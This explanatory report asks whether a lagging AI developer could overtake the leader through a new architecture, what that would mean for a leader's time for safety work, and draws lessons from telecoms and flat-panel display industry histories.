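# Can a lagging AI developer overtake the leader through a new architecture, and what would that mean for safety leads?

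## Leads, followers and changes of architecture

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The leader is the developer, firm or country with the most capable technology at a given time, and the followers are those behind it. The size of the lead matters for safety because some plans, including some developers' policies, assume that a careful leader will be far enough ahead to slow down and spend time making its systems safe.

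An AI developer's lead is easiest to count on while everyone is improving the same kind of system. In other industries, followers have overtaken leaders when the technology changed. Could a change in the basic design of AI systems let a lagging developer do the same? If so, how much of the time that a careful leader had set aside for safety would remain?

### How a language model works

Most of today's leading AI systems have at their core a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

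The program is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. The developer's computers run the network on a passage from a huge collection of text, compare its probabilities for the next piece of text with the piece that came next, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further by showing it examples of good answers and by rewarding it for solving problems or giving responses that human judges prefer. This later training turns a text predictor into an assistant that can hold a conversation or write software.

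All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models and do experiments. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a race between two AI powers, uses the word to include chips, data centers and electricity. The same chips can be used to serve customers, train a stronger model or do safety research, so the more a developer uses for one purpose, the fewer it has for the others.

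A network's architecture determines how information moves through it. Today's leading language models use the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Its central operation, attention, compares each piece of text with the pieces before it and calculates how much weight to give each. In "The dog chased the ball until it burst", attention lets the network connect "it" with "ball". A transformer stacks many layers of this operation. During training it can process every position in a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 2,000 pieces needs about four times as many as a text of 1,000.

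### Three measures of a lead

A phrase such as "six months ahead" can mean several things. Suppose two developers run their best models on the same test, which has no maximum score. The leader's model scores 100 and the follower's scores 88. The capability gap, meaning how much better the leader's best system is than the follower's at one moment, is 12 points. The leader has been gaining 2 points a month, so it scored 88 six months ago. The calendar lag, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, is therefore six months.

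Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. It would be longer than six months, even though the follower has also been gaining 2 points a month, because the follower's gains would slow. Some of its points come from its own research and others from diffusion, the spread of methods from one developer to others through papers, staff moves, copying or theft. (Copying includes distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.) Diffusion slows as the gap closes because the follower has less left to pick up.

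In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If research adds half a point a month and diffusion closes one eighth of the gap, then at a gap of 12 points diffusion adds 1.5 points, for a total of 2. At a gap of 6 it adds 0.75, for a total of 1.25. Near the end the follower gains little more than half a point a month. It closes the first half of the gap in under four months and needs more than seven for the rest.

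Gan's formula gives the total directly. Let G be the gap when the leader stops, a the follower's own research per month, and d the share of the gap that diffusion closes per month. The follower's speed is a + dG, which falls as G falls. Adding up the time it spends on each small slice of the gap gives:

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With G = 12, a = 0.5 and d = 0.125, the answer is ln(4)/0.125, or about 11 months. Changing one assumption at a time pulls the measures further apart:

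| Invented case | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gained 2 points a month; follower relies mostly on diffusion | 12 points | 6 months | 11 months |
| Leader gained 4 points a month; same follower | 12 points | 3 months | 11 months |
| Leader gained 2 points a month; follower gains 2 points a month from its own research alone | 12 points | 6 months | 6 months |

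Calendar lag is most misleading when the leader actually stops. Five months into a halt, the follower in the first row has reached about 95.4 points and the gap has shrunk to 4.6. But the leader passed 95.4 more than two months before it stopped, so the calendar lag has grown to over seven months.

Real-world estimates show the same divergence. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the raw American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group, which publishes forecasts of AI development, explained that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan used these figures to calculate what share of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion. With a catch-up time of twelve months, the share is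 about 80 percent for a raw lead of six months, 94 percent for four months and 58 percent for eight. Nobody has measured the share directly, and the spread suggests that the estimates constrain it only loosely.

Catch-up time also depends on when the follower starts. A follower's research speeds up as it gains compute, so it can close the same gap faster at a later date. In Gan's illustrative scenario, both sides freeze their capabilities while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower would take 12 months to catch up if it broke the freeze on the first day, but fewer than six if it broke the freeze two years later.

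Diffusion can bring a follower up to the leader's level but no further, because at that point there is nothing left to copy. To get ahead, the follower has to do better research than the leader, or the leader has to slow down.

### Architectural shifts and ways of overtaking

Developers can improve a model a great deal without changing its architecture. They can scale it up with more parameters, training text and compute. They can also tune it by cleaning the data, choosing better settings or writing faster code for the chips. A leader's experience carries over well to both, since engineers who have managed one very large training run already know much of what the next one requires.

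An architectural shift, which many writers call a "paradigm shift", is a change in the core design or training method of a technology that makes part of the leader's skill and equipment less useful. Shifts come in degrees, because the leader can lose a little or a lot. If someone found a replacement for attention, and the leader could add it to its existing software and train on the same chips within weeks, the leader would lose very little, however clever the new mathematics. A new training method might hurt the leader more, even with the transformer still in place, if it made the leader's collection of text and its staff's knowledge of how to use that text much less valuable.

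An architectural shift does not by itself change who is ahead, since the leader may be the one who makes it. Whether a follower gains depends on the route it takes. The economists Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, identified three patterns in how Korean industries caught up with foreign ones. Lee (2019), in *Economics of technological leapfrogging*, explains the patterns by imagining three successive generations of a technology: an old one, the one established firms now use, and one just emerging.

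A follower can use the same designs as the leader, in the same order, and catch up by moving faster, with more compute, better engineering or lower costs. In Lee's version of this strategy, the follower starts with the oldest generation of technology, which its owners sell cheaply and no longer guard. This technology is less productive, so the follower has to begin at the cheap end of the market. Lee doubts that a firm can overtake the leader by imitation alone.

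Skipping a stage removes some of that distance at once, because the follower passes over the old generation and adopts the one the leader is using. An AI developer starting today would do this almost automatically, since it would begin from recent published versions of the transformer and never train the models of five years ago. In industry, Lee describes the difficulty as getting access to the technology. The newcomer needs the money to buy it and an owner willing to sell, and patents may stand in the way. If it succeeds, it competes directly with the leader using the same technology, and it still has to move faster or produce more cheaply to overtake.

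Taking a new path means adopting the emerging generation of technology before the leader does. The new technology usually works less well or costs more at first than the one in general use, so the follower accepts early losses for the prospect of better performance later. The follower need not have invented the technology. Lee distinguishes followers that create a new path through their own research from those that adopt an outside invention before the incumbents (the firms established in the old technology) and then improve it.

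Lee and Lim count both stage-skipping and path-creation as leapfrogging, so by their definition Korea's makers of memory chips and cars leapfrogged by skipping stages. Here it means only overtaking a leader by moving to a new technology, rather than by advancing faster in the old one. The narrower definition is useful because the two kinds of overtaking look different to the leader. A follower speeding up on the same path gives some warning, since the capability gap narrows on tests that both developers already use. A follower on a new path may score badly on those tests for a long time and then improve quickly. Its calendar lag may not have a clear meaning, because the leader was never at the point where the follower is now.

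### Safety leads and the safety tax

The safety tax is the extra time, extra money or lost capability involved in making an AI system safe. Researchers also call it the alignment tax, alignment being the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, describes two extremes. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness. According to the entry, the actual tax probably lies between these extremes, so developers can either accept it or find methods that lower it.

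As examples of the alignment tax, the AI Futures Project mentions keeping a model's reasoning in a form humans can read, paying for other AI systems to monitor it at work, and even using safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. It is harder to put a single number on the tax. Young (2026) writes in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that researchers constantly refer to the idea but that, as far as Young knows, it had no mathematical definition.

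A leader can use its lead to absorb the tax. The safety lead is the part of a lead that a developer could spend on safety work before a follower overtakes it. In the example above, the leader could halt for at most 11 months. Its safety lead is shorter because it would need time to notice the follower approaching and then restart its own research. If noticing takes two months and restarting takes one, the safety lead is about eight months.

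A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. Gan shows that it stays in front indefinitely as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the example is half a point a month. If the leader cut its pace from 2 points a month to 1, the gap would shrink from 12 points towards 4 and settle there. The leader would stay in first place, but the follower's catch-up time would fall from 11 months to five and a half. Some safety work can also lengthen the lead. If better security against theft and copying cut diffusion by half, the original catch-up time of 11 months would rise to nearly 15.

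A developer might give up months of progress in a competitive business partly because safety research accumulates. In Gan's model, whatever researchers learn now reduces the danger of every later and stronger system, though a slower developer also spends more months exposed to the systems it already has. In a set of slides, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) suggested that safety might also require significant extra work after developers have finished building an advanced AI, or that operating the AI safely might at first greatly reduce its performance. In either case, a developer with a rival close behind could lose its place by being careful. Bostrom guessed that the gap between the leader and the nearest follower might be a couple of years if developers shared little, a few months if they shared a lot, and zero if they shared everything.

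Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He hopes to gain that time through coordination among companies and governments. A single developer, or a single country with the lead that the AI Futures Project describes, would struggle to gain two years alone.

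Building a lead to use later for safety also has a drawback. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, even if a leading company can also pull others towards better practices. He says Anthropic has several times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he is describing the record of the company he runs.

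A leader planning a pause has to estimate the follower's research speed, and an estimate based on the obvious evidence, the follower's record with the current design, can be too low if the follower finds a new architecture. Suppose that the follower in the example finds one that raises its own research from half a point to 3 points a month, while diffusion continues as before. It would then catch a paused leader in a little over three months instead of 11, so it would overtake the leader during a five-month pause for safety work that would have been comfortable before. Even if the leader cancelled the pause and kept gaining its usual 2 points a month, the follower would catch up in just over seven months.

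## Telecoms: digital switching, mobile standards and smartphones

The basic technology of telephone equipment has changed several times since the 1970s, and followers have tried to use most of those changes to get ahead. Some succeeded, while others spent heavily on new technology and gained little. China's Huawei overtook Sweden's Ericsson mostly by building equipment to the same technical standards.

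| Change | Leader before | Leader after | Time taken | What the follower did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical to digital exchanges, in China | Foreign makers | Huawei | 8 years (1990–1998) | Copied, hired experienced engineers, sold to rural areas first |
| Analog to digital mobile networks, in Korea | Foreign makers | Samsung and LG, in CDMA phones | 5 years (1991–1996) | Developed an unproven American technology |
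| Analog to digital phones, worldwide | Motorola | Nokia | About 7 years (1991–1998) | Moved early to a shared European standard |
| Older phones to touchscreen smartphones | Nokia | Samsung and Apple | About 5 years (2007–2012) | Apple wrote new software; Samsung adopted Google's |
| China's own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA | Makers using international standards | No change | Phase-out began after 5 years | Built a large network that no other major market copied |
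| WiMAX as the 4G standard | Makers using the GSM family of standards | No change | Operators gave up within about 10 years | Launched before the rival standard was ready |
| Network equipment, worldwide | Ericsson | Huawei | 12 years (2000–2012), by total sales | Cheaper and different designs within shared standards |

### Digital exchanges in China

A telephone exchange connects a caller's line to the line the caller wants. In older electromechanical exchanges, magnets moved metal contacts until they formed a continuous circuit between the two telephones. A digital exchange turns the voice into a stream of numbers, and computers direct the stream to the right line. Manufacturers therefore needed less skill in precision mechanics and much more in software and chips.

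Ericsson survived this architectural shift by making it early. It had sold electromechanical exchanges since the 1920s. In 1970 it began researching digital ones with Sweden's state telephone operator, and in 1977 it launched the AXE, a modular exchange that it could adapt to different national networks. *Catch-up Strategy of an Emerging Firm in an Emerging Country* (Joo, Oh and Lee, 2016) reports that by 1989 Ericsson had 13 percent of the world market for landline exchanges. It also had 40 percent of the market for mobile systems, partly because the AXE could work with several incompatible mobile standards.

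China had few telephones and no modern exchange industry in the 1980s. Its government let foreign companies sell to Chinese customers if they brought their technology, usually through joint ventures. Mu and Lee (2005), in *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up*, studied how local companies then displaced the foreign ones. According to Lee's summary of that study in *Making a Technological Catch-up* (2005), the successful Chinese research took place outside the joint ventures. Local organizations hired engineers who had worked in the ventures, watched production there, or helped adapt the foreign products to Chinese networks. The first major result was a digital exchange called the HJD-04. An army research center started the project, a purchasing company under the telecommunications ministry managed and paid for it, and a factory that had made electromechanical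 exchanges produced the new exchange.

Huawei began in 1987 as a distributor of imported exchanges and decided in 1990 to make its own. Its engineers reverse-engineered an imported device the next year to build an analog exchange for 512 lines. Huawei then hired people who had worked on the HJD-04 and in 1993 launched a digital exchange for 2,000 lines. It sold this exchange in small cities and rural areas, where the foreign companies had shown little interest. It entered the big cities with a 10,000-line upgrade in 1995, and by 1998 it was China's largest supplier of digital exchanges.

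The government helped by protecting the market. In 1996 it stopped arranging foreign loans for imported exchanges and began imposing tariffs on imported equipment. From 1997 the ministry held yearly conferences where it urged regional telephone administrations to buy Chinese equipment, and state banks lent them money to do so. Lee reports that local companies' market share rose from 63.1 percent in 1995 to 84.8 percent in 1996 and 94.9 percent in 1997. Those figures count joint ventures with foreign companies as local, so they mainly measure the collapse of imports. Chinese-owned companies made their fastest gains from 1998, after the conferences and bank lending began. Protection seems to have mattered a good deal, but Huawei already had a working digital exchange three years before the tariffs.

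China's exchange makers never had to master the last electromechanical designs, but foreign leaders were already selling digital exchanges. Ericsson had launched the AXE sixteen years before Huawei's first digital exchange. The shift to digital lowered the barrier to entry, and the Chinese firms then overtook the leaders inside China through lower prices, attention to neglected customers and government support.

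### Korea's bet on CDMA

Korea chose a much less certain technology. At the end of the 1980s it relied on foreign mobile equipment, and its analog network was running out of capacity. Engineers elsewhere were replacing analog systems with digital ones based on time division multiple access (TDMA), in which phones sharing a radio channel take turns to transmit in short time slots. Europe's common standard, GSM, worked this way. Qualcomm, then a small American company, was developing an alternative called code division multiple access (CDMA), in which phones all transmit at once on the same frequencies and the receiver tells them apart by each phone's code.

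ETRI, a Korean state research institute, had planned to develop TDMA before it switched to CDMA. Its own history, *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, gives two main reasons for the change. ETRI expected CDMA to carry three times as many users as TDMA, and it feared that adopting a technology that Europe and North America had almost finished would leave Korea dependent on them again. Voice&Data, a trade magazine, gives more weight to Qualcomm's willingness to develop the system jointly. ETRI and Qualcomm signed an agreement in May 1991, when nobody had run a commercial CDMA network. Korean manufacturers preferred GSM, and the commerce ministry argued for TDMA while the communications ministry pressed ahead with CDMA.

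Korea made a useful contribution to the partnership. Qualcomm had the core technology but needed research money, engineers and manufacturing facilities, according to Lee. ETRI and Korean companies had developed a digital telephone exchange in the 1980s, and ETRI built its first CDMA prototype by joining Qualcomm's test system to a later model of that exchange. ETRI worked out the detailed design itself rather than wait for Qualcomm's blueprints. The first test call came in April 1994, and commercial service began in 1996.

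Lee argues that a follower adopting a new technology risks choosing the wrong one and finding no buyers for its products. Agreement on a standard reduced both risks for the Korean companies that adopted CDMA. An American industry association adopted CDMA as a digital standard in 1993, before any market existed, so the Korean companies knew which specification their products had to meet. The Korean government then made CDMA the national standard, which guaranteed them customers at home.

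Adopting CDMA early gave Korean phone makers a head start in every country that later chose it. Samsung said it supplied 60 to 80 percent of the phones that new customers of the American operator Sprint PCS activated in one quarter of the late 1990s. RCR Wireless noted that Nokia and Motorola had not yet brought out CDMA phones in large numbers. Choi (2010), in *Korea achieved the impossible within 20 years*, puts the Korean share of the world handset market at about 40 percent by 2010 and says that Korean makers had passed Nokia in the United States, the largest CDMA market.

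Korea still relied partly on foreign technology. Fierce Network's *SPOTLIGHT* reports that Korean phone makers paid Qualcomm about $2.63 billion in royalties over ten years, at 5.25 percent of the factory price for phones sold in Korea and 5.75 percent for exports. CDMA also didn't make Samsung the world leader, because most countries used GSM, and Nokia was far ahead in GSM phones. ETRI and Choi both celebrate the decision to use CDMA, but neither asks how Korean companies would have done if they had put the same effort into GSM phones, which Samsung later sold in large numbers.

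### Motorola, Nokia, Apple and Samsung

Nokia had itself overtaken an earlier leader, Motorola, in the second half of the 1990s. Giachetti and Marchi (2017), in *Successive changes in leadership in the worldwide mobile phone industry*, study mobile phone makers from the early 1980s to 2012 and identify this change of leadership and one other, when Samsung caught up with Nokia in the first half of the 2010s. They argue that a change in technology, regulation or demand opens a window of opportunity, a period in which the barriers that held followers back are lower. A follower is more likely to catch up if it competes aggressively during that period, taking many different kinds of action forcefully. With only two changes of leadership to study, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

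Motorola, an American company, led in analog phones. Europe's analog networks used several incompatible systems, so a phone that worked in one country might not work in the next. From 1991, GSM replaced them with a single digital standard, and a maker could sell the same design across the continent and soon in much of the rest of the world. Nokia moved early, while Motorola, which also made GSM phones, had a large analog business in the United States and was slower to turn to digital. Nokia passed it in 1998. Motorola still had a substantial business long afterwards. In one quarter of 2007, it shipped 35.5 million phones, 13 percent of the world total, according to RCR Wireless.

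The smartphone did much more damage to Nokia. Nokia had entered this market early too, and in the mid-2000s most smartphones ran Symbian, the operating system Nokia used. But Symbian had been designed for small devices with keypads. In 2007 Apple, which had never made a phone, released the iPhone, with a touchscreen and software derived from its computers. The next year it let outside programmers sell applications for it. Google offered phone makers a rival system, Android, for free. Nokia's factories, radio engineering and worldwide network of shops were still useful, but buyers increasingly chose phones for their software, and Nokia's was now behind.

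Samsung overtook Nokia in 2012 largely with Google's Android software. As a follower, it adopted this outside invention early and improved on it, and it already had the factories to make phones on a very large scale. Nokia gave up on Symbian, adopted Microsoft's phone software and then sold Microsoft its phone business. TelecomTV's *Huawei Becomes World's 3rd Largest Mobile Phone Vendor in Q2 2015* (2015) reports that Microsoft had 6 percent of the world market by the second quarter of 2015. Samsung shipped 89 million phones in that quarter and Apple about 47 million.

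Apple and Samsung have stayed at the top since. Counterpoint Research (2025) estimated that Apple had 20 percent of smartphone shipments in 2025 and Samsung 19 percent. The two are so close that market researchers disagree about when Apple moved ahead. Evertiq (2026) cites figures from the research firm Omdia that put Apple first for the third year in a row, while TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) reports that Apple passed Samsung over a full year for the first time since 2011.

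### TD-SCDMA and WiMAX

Korea had succeeded by backing a new standard, CDMA. China tried the same approach in the third generation of mobile networks (3G) with its own standard, TD-SCDMA, which the Chinese company Datang developed. The two main international standards, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, used separate frequency bands for sending and receiving. TD-SCDMA used one band for both and switched rapidly between them, so an operator could give more time to downloads, which make up most traffic.

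TD-SCDMA was late. When phones using it did badly in tests, the research firm iSuppli wrote that Beijing could either abandon the standard or delay 3G again, as RCR Wireless reported at the time. The government chose to delay, and in 2009 it licensed China Mobile to build a TD-SCDMA network and gave the country's two other operators licenses for W-CDMA and CDMA2000. This ensured that one operator would use the new standard without making the whole country depend on it, but China Mobile had to compete using the least mature of the three technologies.

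China Mobile signed up more than 200 million customers for its TD-SCDMA network. Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014) put the company's spending on TD-SCDMA, including the promotion of compatible phones, at an estimated 200 billion yuan, or about $32 billion according to RCR Wireless' *RIP*. By then the company had decided to phase the network out after five years, as customers moved to 4G. A former Datang engineer interviewed by TechNode (2011) said Datang had earned little in license fees, and he thought China had got nothing out of the standard. By the time of the interview, he was working for Huawei on TD-LTE, the 4G successor to TD-SCDMA.

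TD-LTE is the version of the 4G standard LTE that uses a single band for sending and receiving. Because it shares most of its design with the version that uses separate bands, manufacturers could make chips and phones that worked with both, and TD-LTE avoided the isolation that had made TD-SCDMA so expensive. Chinese organizations played a large part in writing the standard, and CCSA (2012), the Chinese standards association, said that China had submitted 45 percent of the technical contributions. Leading foreign companies now needed Chinese partners. In April 2010, Ericsson signed a cooperation agreement with Datang, probably to get a foothold in China Mobile's planned 4G network (3G4G, *Softbank and Ericsson for TD-LTE as well*, 2010). This experience was still useful in 5G, because most 5G networks also use a single band in their main frequencies.

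Researchers disagree about how to judge TD-SCDMA. Yan and Li, in *Balancing Between 'De Facto' and 'De Jure' in Standard-setting Strategy*, count it as a success for a latecomer country trying to set a standard. Shan and Jolly compare it with China's path-following in GSM and conclude that leapfrogging brings more problems. TD-SCDMA plausibly prepared China for 4G and 5G, but the 45 percent figure comes from a Chinese body and counts documents, which vary greatly in importance. Huawei also gained much of its experience with the international standards, and was selling equipment based on them in Europe before China had any commercial 3G network.

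WiMAX, a wireless broadband standard that the American chipmaker Intel promoted, benefited its backers less. Korea developed a version called WiBro in much the same way as it had developed CDMA. ETRI and Samsung worked on the technology together, the government licensed operators to use it, and service began in 2006, more than three years before the first commercial LTE network. In the United States, Sprint chose WiMAX for its 4G service.

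Most of the world's operators, however, already ran networks from the GSM family. LTE was the natural next step for them, since a phone could fall back on the older network wherever 4G coverage ran out. Once they had committed to LTE, phone and chip makers had far more customers for LTE products than for WiMAX ones. Sprint turned to LTE in 2012 and closed its WiMAX network in 2016, and the Korean operators shut down WiBro at the end of 2018. Korea had repeated most of the steps that worked with CDMA, including state research, an early launch and an agreed standard, but this time too few foreign operators adopted its technology.

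### Huawei and Ericsson

Huawei's rise in network equipment depended much less on choosing a new standard. In 2000 it had sales of $1.93 billion, about one-fifteenth of Ericsson's $29.26 billion. Protection at home had not yet helped its mobile business much, since foreign companies dominated the Chinese mobile market and local companies had held less than 5 percent of it until 1999. Huawei therefore looked abroad, starting with developing countries.

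Huawei's rivals did very badly in the 2000s. Investment in telecommunications infrastructure in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from $241 billion in 2000 to $150 billion in 2002. Ericsson's sales dropped by 40 percent, partly because it moved its phone business into a joint venture with Sony. Nortel of Canada, the largest seller in 2000, filed for bankruptcy protection in 2009. Huawei, meanwhile, kept spending more than a tenth of its revenue on research, and in 2004 Chinese state banks gave it credit lines of $10.6 billion.

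In the same year Huawei beat Ericsson to a 3G contract with the Dutch operator Telfort. Both companies sold W-CDMA, the standard the network used, but Huawei had split the base station (the equipment that links phones to the network) into separate parts, so Telfort could upgrade its existing sites instead of building new ones. This cut the total cost of owning the network by about a third. In 2009 Huawei delivered one of the world's first LTE networks, in Norway.

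Joo and colleagues asked whether Huawei had caught up by using the same technology as Ericsson or a different one. They examined the patents that the two companies filed at the European Patent Office from 2000 to 2010, 2,364 from Huawei and 5,390 from Ericsson, together with the earlier patents and scientific papers that these cited. First they checked that the companies worked in the same fields. If p and q are the shares of each company's patents that fall in a given field, their measure is:

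proximity = Σpq / (√Σp² × √Σq²)

The sums run over all fields. The score ranges from 0 for two companies with no patent field in common to 1 for two with the same mix of patents. Huawei and Ericsson scored 0.912, compared with an average of 0.75 for pairs of American manufacturers in the same sector.

Huawei and Ericsson drew on quite different earlier work, however. An index of how much the two companies cited the same outside patents was only 0.045, compared with 0.39 for Samsung and Sony in an earlier study and roughly 0.015 to 0.024 for two companies picked at random. Over the decade, Huawei's patents cited Ericsson's less and less and Huawei's own more and more. By the late 2000s, Huawei cited its own patents almost as much as Ericsson cited its own. For most of the period, Huawei's patents also cited newer patents and more scientific literature than Ericsson's did. Joo and colleagues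 conclude that Huawei began by imitating and then overtook Ericsson by taking a different technological path.

The evidence for a different path is suggestive, but the two companies differed only in how they engineered their networks, since both were building GSM, W-CDMA and LTE. Patent examiners add many of the citations at the European office, so a citation does not prove that an inventor learned from the earlier patent. The study also examined Huawei because it had succeeded, so it does not show how many followers took their own path and failed. Patent counts cannot establish its conclusion that technology mattered more than low costs, the home market or state support, although ZTE, China's other large equipment maker, had much of the same state support and stayed well behind.

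Huawei's patent filings gave some warning that its sales would overtake Ericsson's. It passed Ericsson in yearly filings at the American patent office in 2007 and at the European office in 2008, but its total sales did not pass Ericsson's until 2012. Even that date is too early for a like-for-like comparison, because phones made up 22 percent of Huawei's sales in 2012, while Ericsson's sales no longer included any. In 2013 Huawei reported sales of $39.4 billion and Ericsson $35.4 billion. If phones were again 22 percent of Huawei's total, its other businesses sold about $31 billion, still less than Ericsson.

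Huawei now clearly leads in network equipment. The research firm Dell'Oro estimates that Huawei had 31 percent of world telecom equipment revenue in the first half of 2025, compared with 13 percent for Nokia, 12 percent for Ericsson and 10 percent for ZTE (TelecomLead, *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*). Part of this lead comes from Huawei's home market. Outside China its share was 21 percent, much closer to Nokia's 17 percent and Ericsson's 16 percent. TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026) reports that in the narrower market for mobile radio equipment, Ericsson was still the largest supplier outside China in 2025.

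The United States and several of its allies have also kept Huawei out of their networks, which protects Ericsson and Nokia there much as Chinese tariffs once protected Huawei. The restrictions have not restored the old leaders' position elsewhere. RCR Wireless' *Telecom equipment market rebounds* (2025) reports Dell'Oro's estimate that Huawei's share of world revenue has risen by about three percentage points since the American campaign began. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026), Huawei also gained share outside China in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost roughly three points there.

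## Flat-panel displays: from Japan to Korea to China

Japanese companies turned the liquid-crystal display (LCD), an American invention, into an industry that eventually replaced the cathode-ray tube. Korea then overtook Japan in LCDs, and China overtook Korea, without a comparable change in technology. Both did so mainly by building larger factories, often when the rest of the industry was losing money. Korean companies have since moved to a newer kind of screen, the OLED, where they still earn most of the revenue.

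### From cathode-ray tubes to liquid crystals

A cathode-ray tube is a large glass vacuum bulb. An electron gun at the back sweeps a beam across the screen line by line, making its coating glow. An LCD has a thin layer of liquid crystal between two sheets of glass, usually with a lamp behind them. A voltage across the crystal changes how much light gets through each dot, or pixel, and in the better LCDs a tiny transistor on the glass controls each one. Experience with vacuum tubes and electron guns was of little use for making LCDs, but chipmakers already knew how to lay down and etch very thin layers.

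RCA, which had led the American market for color televisions, demonstrated an LCD in New York in May 1968. The display showed two moving lines in black and white. According to Murtha, Lenway and Hart (2004), in *Industry Creation and the New Geography of Innovation*, many people in the room hoped it would lead to a flat television. Engineers at Sharp in Japan saw the news reports and asked RCA to make LCDs for their calculators. RCA thought the technology was too immature to manufacture, so in 1970 it sold Sharp a license instead. Sharp brought out an LCD calculator in 1973. RCA briefly tried making LCDs the same year, then sold the plant to the watch company Timex.

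Sharp had less to lose from LCDs because it had no tube factory of its own. Its managers blamed this for the company's weakness in televisions, according to Hart's *Flat Panel Displays*. Sharp also chose to put LCDs in calculators, which needed only a few small digits. Sales of calculators and watches paid for decades of improvement before LCDs were good enough for television, where they still had only about 10 percent of sales in 2005. LCDs did not cause the decline of American television makers, however. *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, notes that cheaper Japanese sets were already selling in large numbers in the United States in the 1960s.

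By 1988 Sharp and a joint project of IBM and Toshiba had each built a color LCD of about 14 inches. Mass production was much harder, because a single particle of dust could ruin a panel. When IBM and Toshiba's joint company, DTI, began production in Japan in 1991, its yield (the share of panels good enough to sell) was below 10 percent. Each working panel cost the early manufacturers $2,000 to $3,000. DTI's yield rose to about 40 percent within a year. IBM released its first ThinkPad notebook computer in late 1992, and it was so popular that screens ran short across the industry.

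American companies that tried to catch up from home failed. In 1990 a group of small manufacturers asked for duties on Japanese screens, although none of them had decided to build a high-volume factory. The duties that followed covered screens but not finished computers, so notebook makers moved their assembly abroad. Murtha and colleagues quote a market analyst who thought the duties had helped Japanese manufacturers charge higher prices elsewhere and pay for new capacity. Corning, which made the glass, and Applied Materials, which made production equipment, did much better by running their display businesses from Japan.

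### Why larger glass makes cheaper screens

A display factory makes several panels at once on a large sheet of glass, called the substrate, and then cuts them apart. A generation is a sheet size and the machines that can handle it. Moving to a new generation means building a new production line. Hart counts six such moves between 1991 and 2005, or one every 2.3 years.

A larger glass sheet costs more to process but usually less per panel, because each machine handles more panels in one pass and the panels may fit the glass with less waste. Murtha and colleagues give figures for 12.1-inch notebook screens. A second-generation sheet, at 360 by 465 millimeters, held two of them. A third-generation sheet, at 550 by 650 millimeters, had 2.1 times the area and held six.

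The cost of each panel that a factory can sell is:

cost per good panel = cost of processing a sheet / (panels per sheet × yield)

Suppose that processing a sheet, including a share of the cost of the factory, comes to $600 on the second-generation line and $1,000 on the third:

| Production line (invented costs) | Panels per sheet | Yield | Cost per good panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation, well established | 2 | 85% | $353 |
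| Third generation, newly opened | 6 | 50% | $333 |
| Third generation, well established | 6 | 85% | $196 |

The new line is cheaper even while half its panels are defective, and it matches the old line's cost at a yield of about 47 percent. The old line's owner cannot close the gap through better workmanship, because even a perfect yield would lower the old line's cost only to $300.

Factories, however, became far more expensive, much as each generation of leading AI models has needed more compute. First-generation LCD factories cost around $150 million each, and third-generation factories cost $600 million to $800 million. Seventh-generation factories cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion, according to Hart.

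### Investing in a slump

The industry calls its swings between shortage and glut the crystal cycle. Display Daily's *Is the crystal cycle broken* describes the usual sequence. When screens are scarce, prices rise, and manufacturers raise money to build factories. The new factories produce more screens than customers want, so prices fall and investment stops until demand catches up. Display Daily's *LCD industry stability could break out* explains that the cause is the delay between ordering a factory and selling its output. Manufacturers all order when prices are high, so their factories open together.

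A company that builds during a slump can have its factory ready for the next shortage. Suppose, in the example above, that a glut pushes the price of a panel down to $300. The leader, whose second-generation line is well established, loses $53 on each panel and postpones its next factory. The follower has money from another business and orders a third-generation line. By the time that line runs well, the price has recovered to $400. If each company processes 30,000 sheets a month, the leader sells 51,000 panels and earns $2.4 million, while the follower sells 153,000 and earns $31.2 million. The leader can now order the same equipment, but its factory may open in the next glut, and the follower has far more money for the generation after that.

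*Metanational Learning in TFT-LCD Industry* (Asakawa, 2007) quotes the management scholar John Mathews on how Samsung and LG entered the flat-panel industry. In the downturn of 1993–94, they set up research centers in Japan and hired Japanese engineers who had lost their jobs. They invested heavily in the next downturn, in 1995–96. Taiwanese companies bought technology from Japanese firms during a third downturn, in 1997–98, and more Taiwanese companies entered the industry in 2001.

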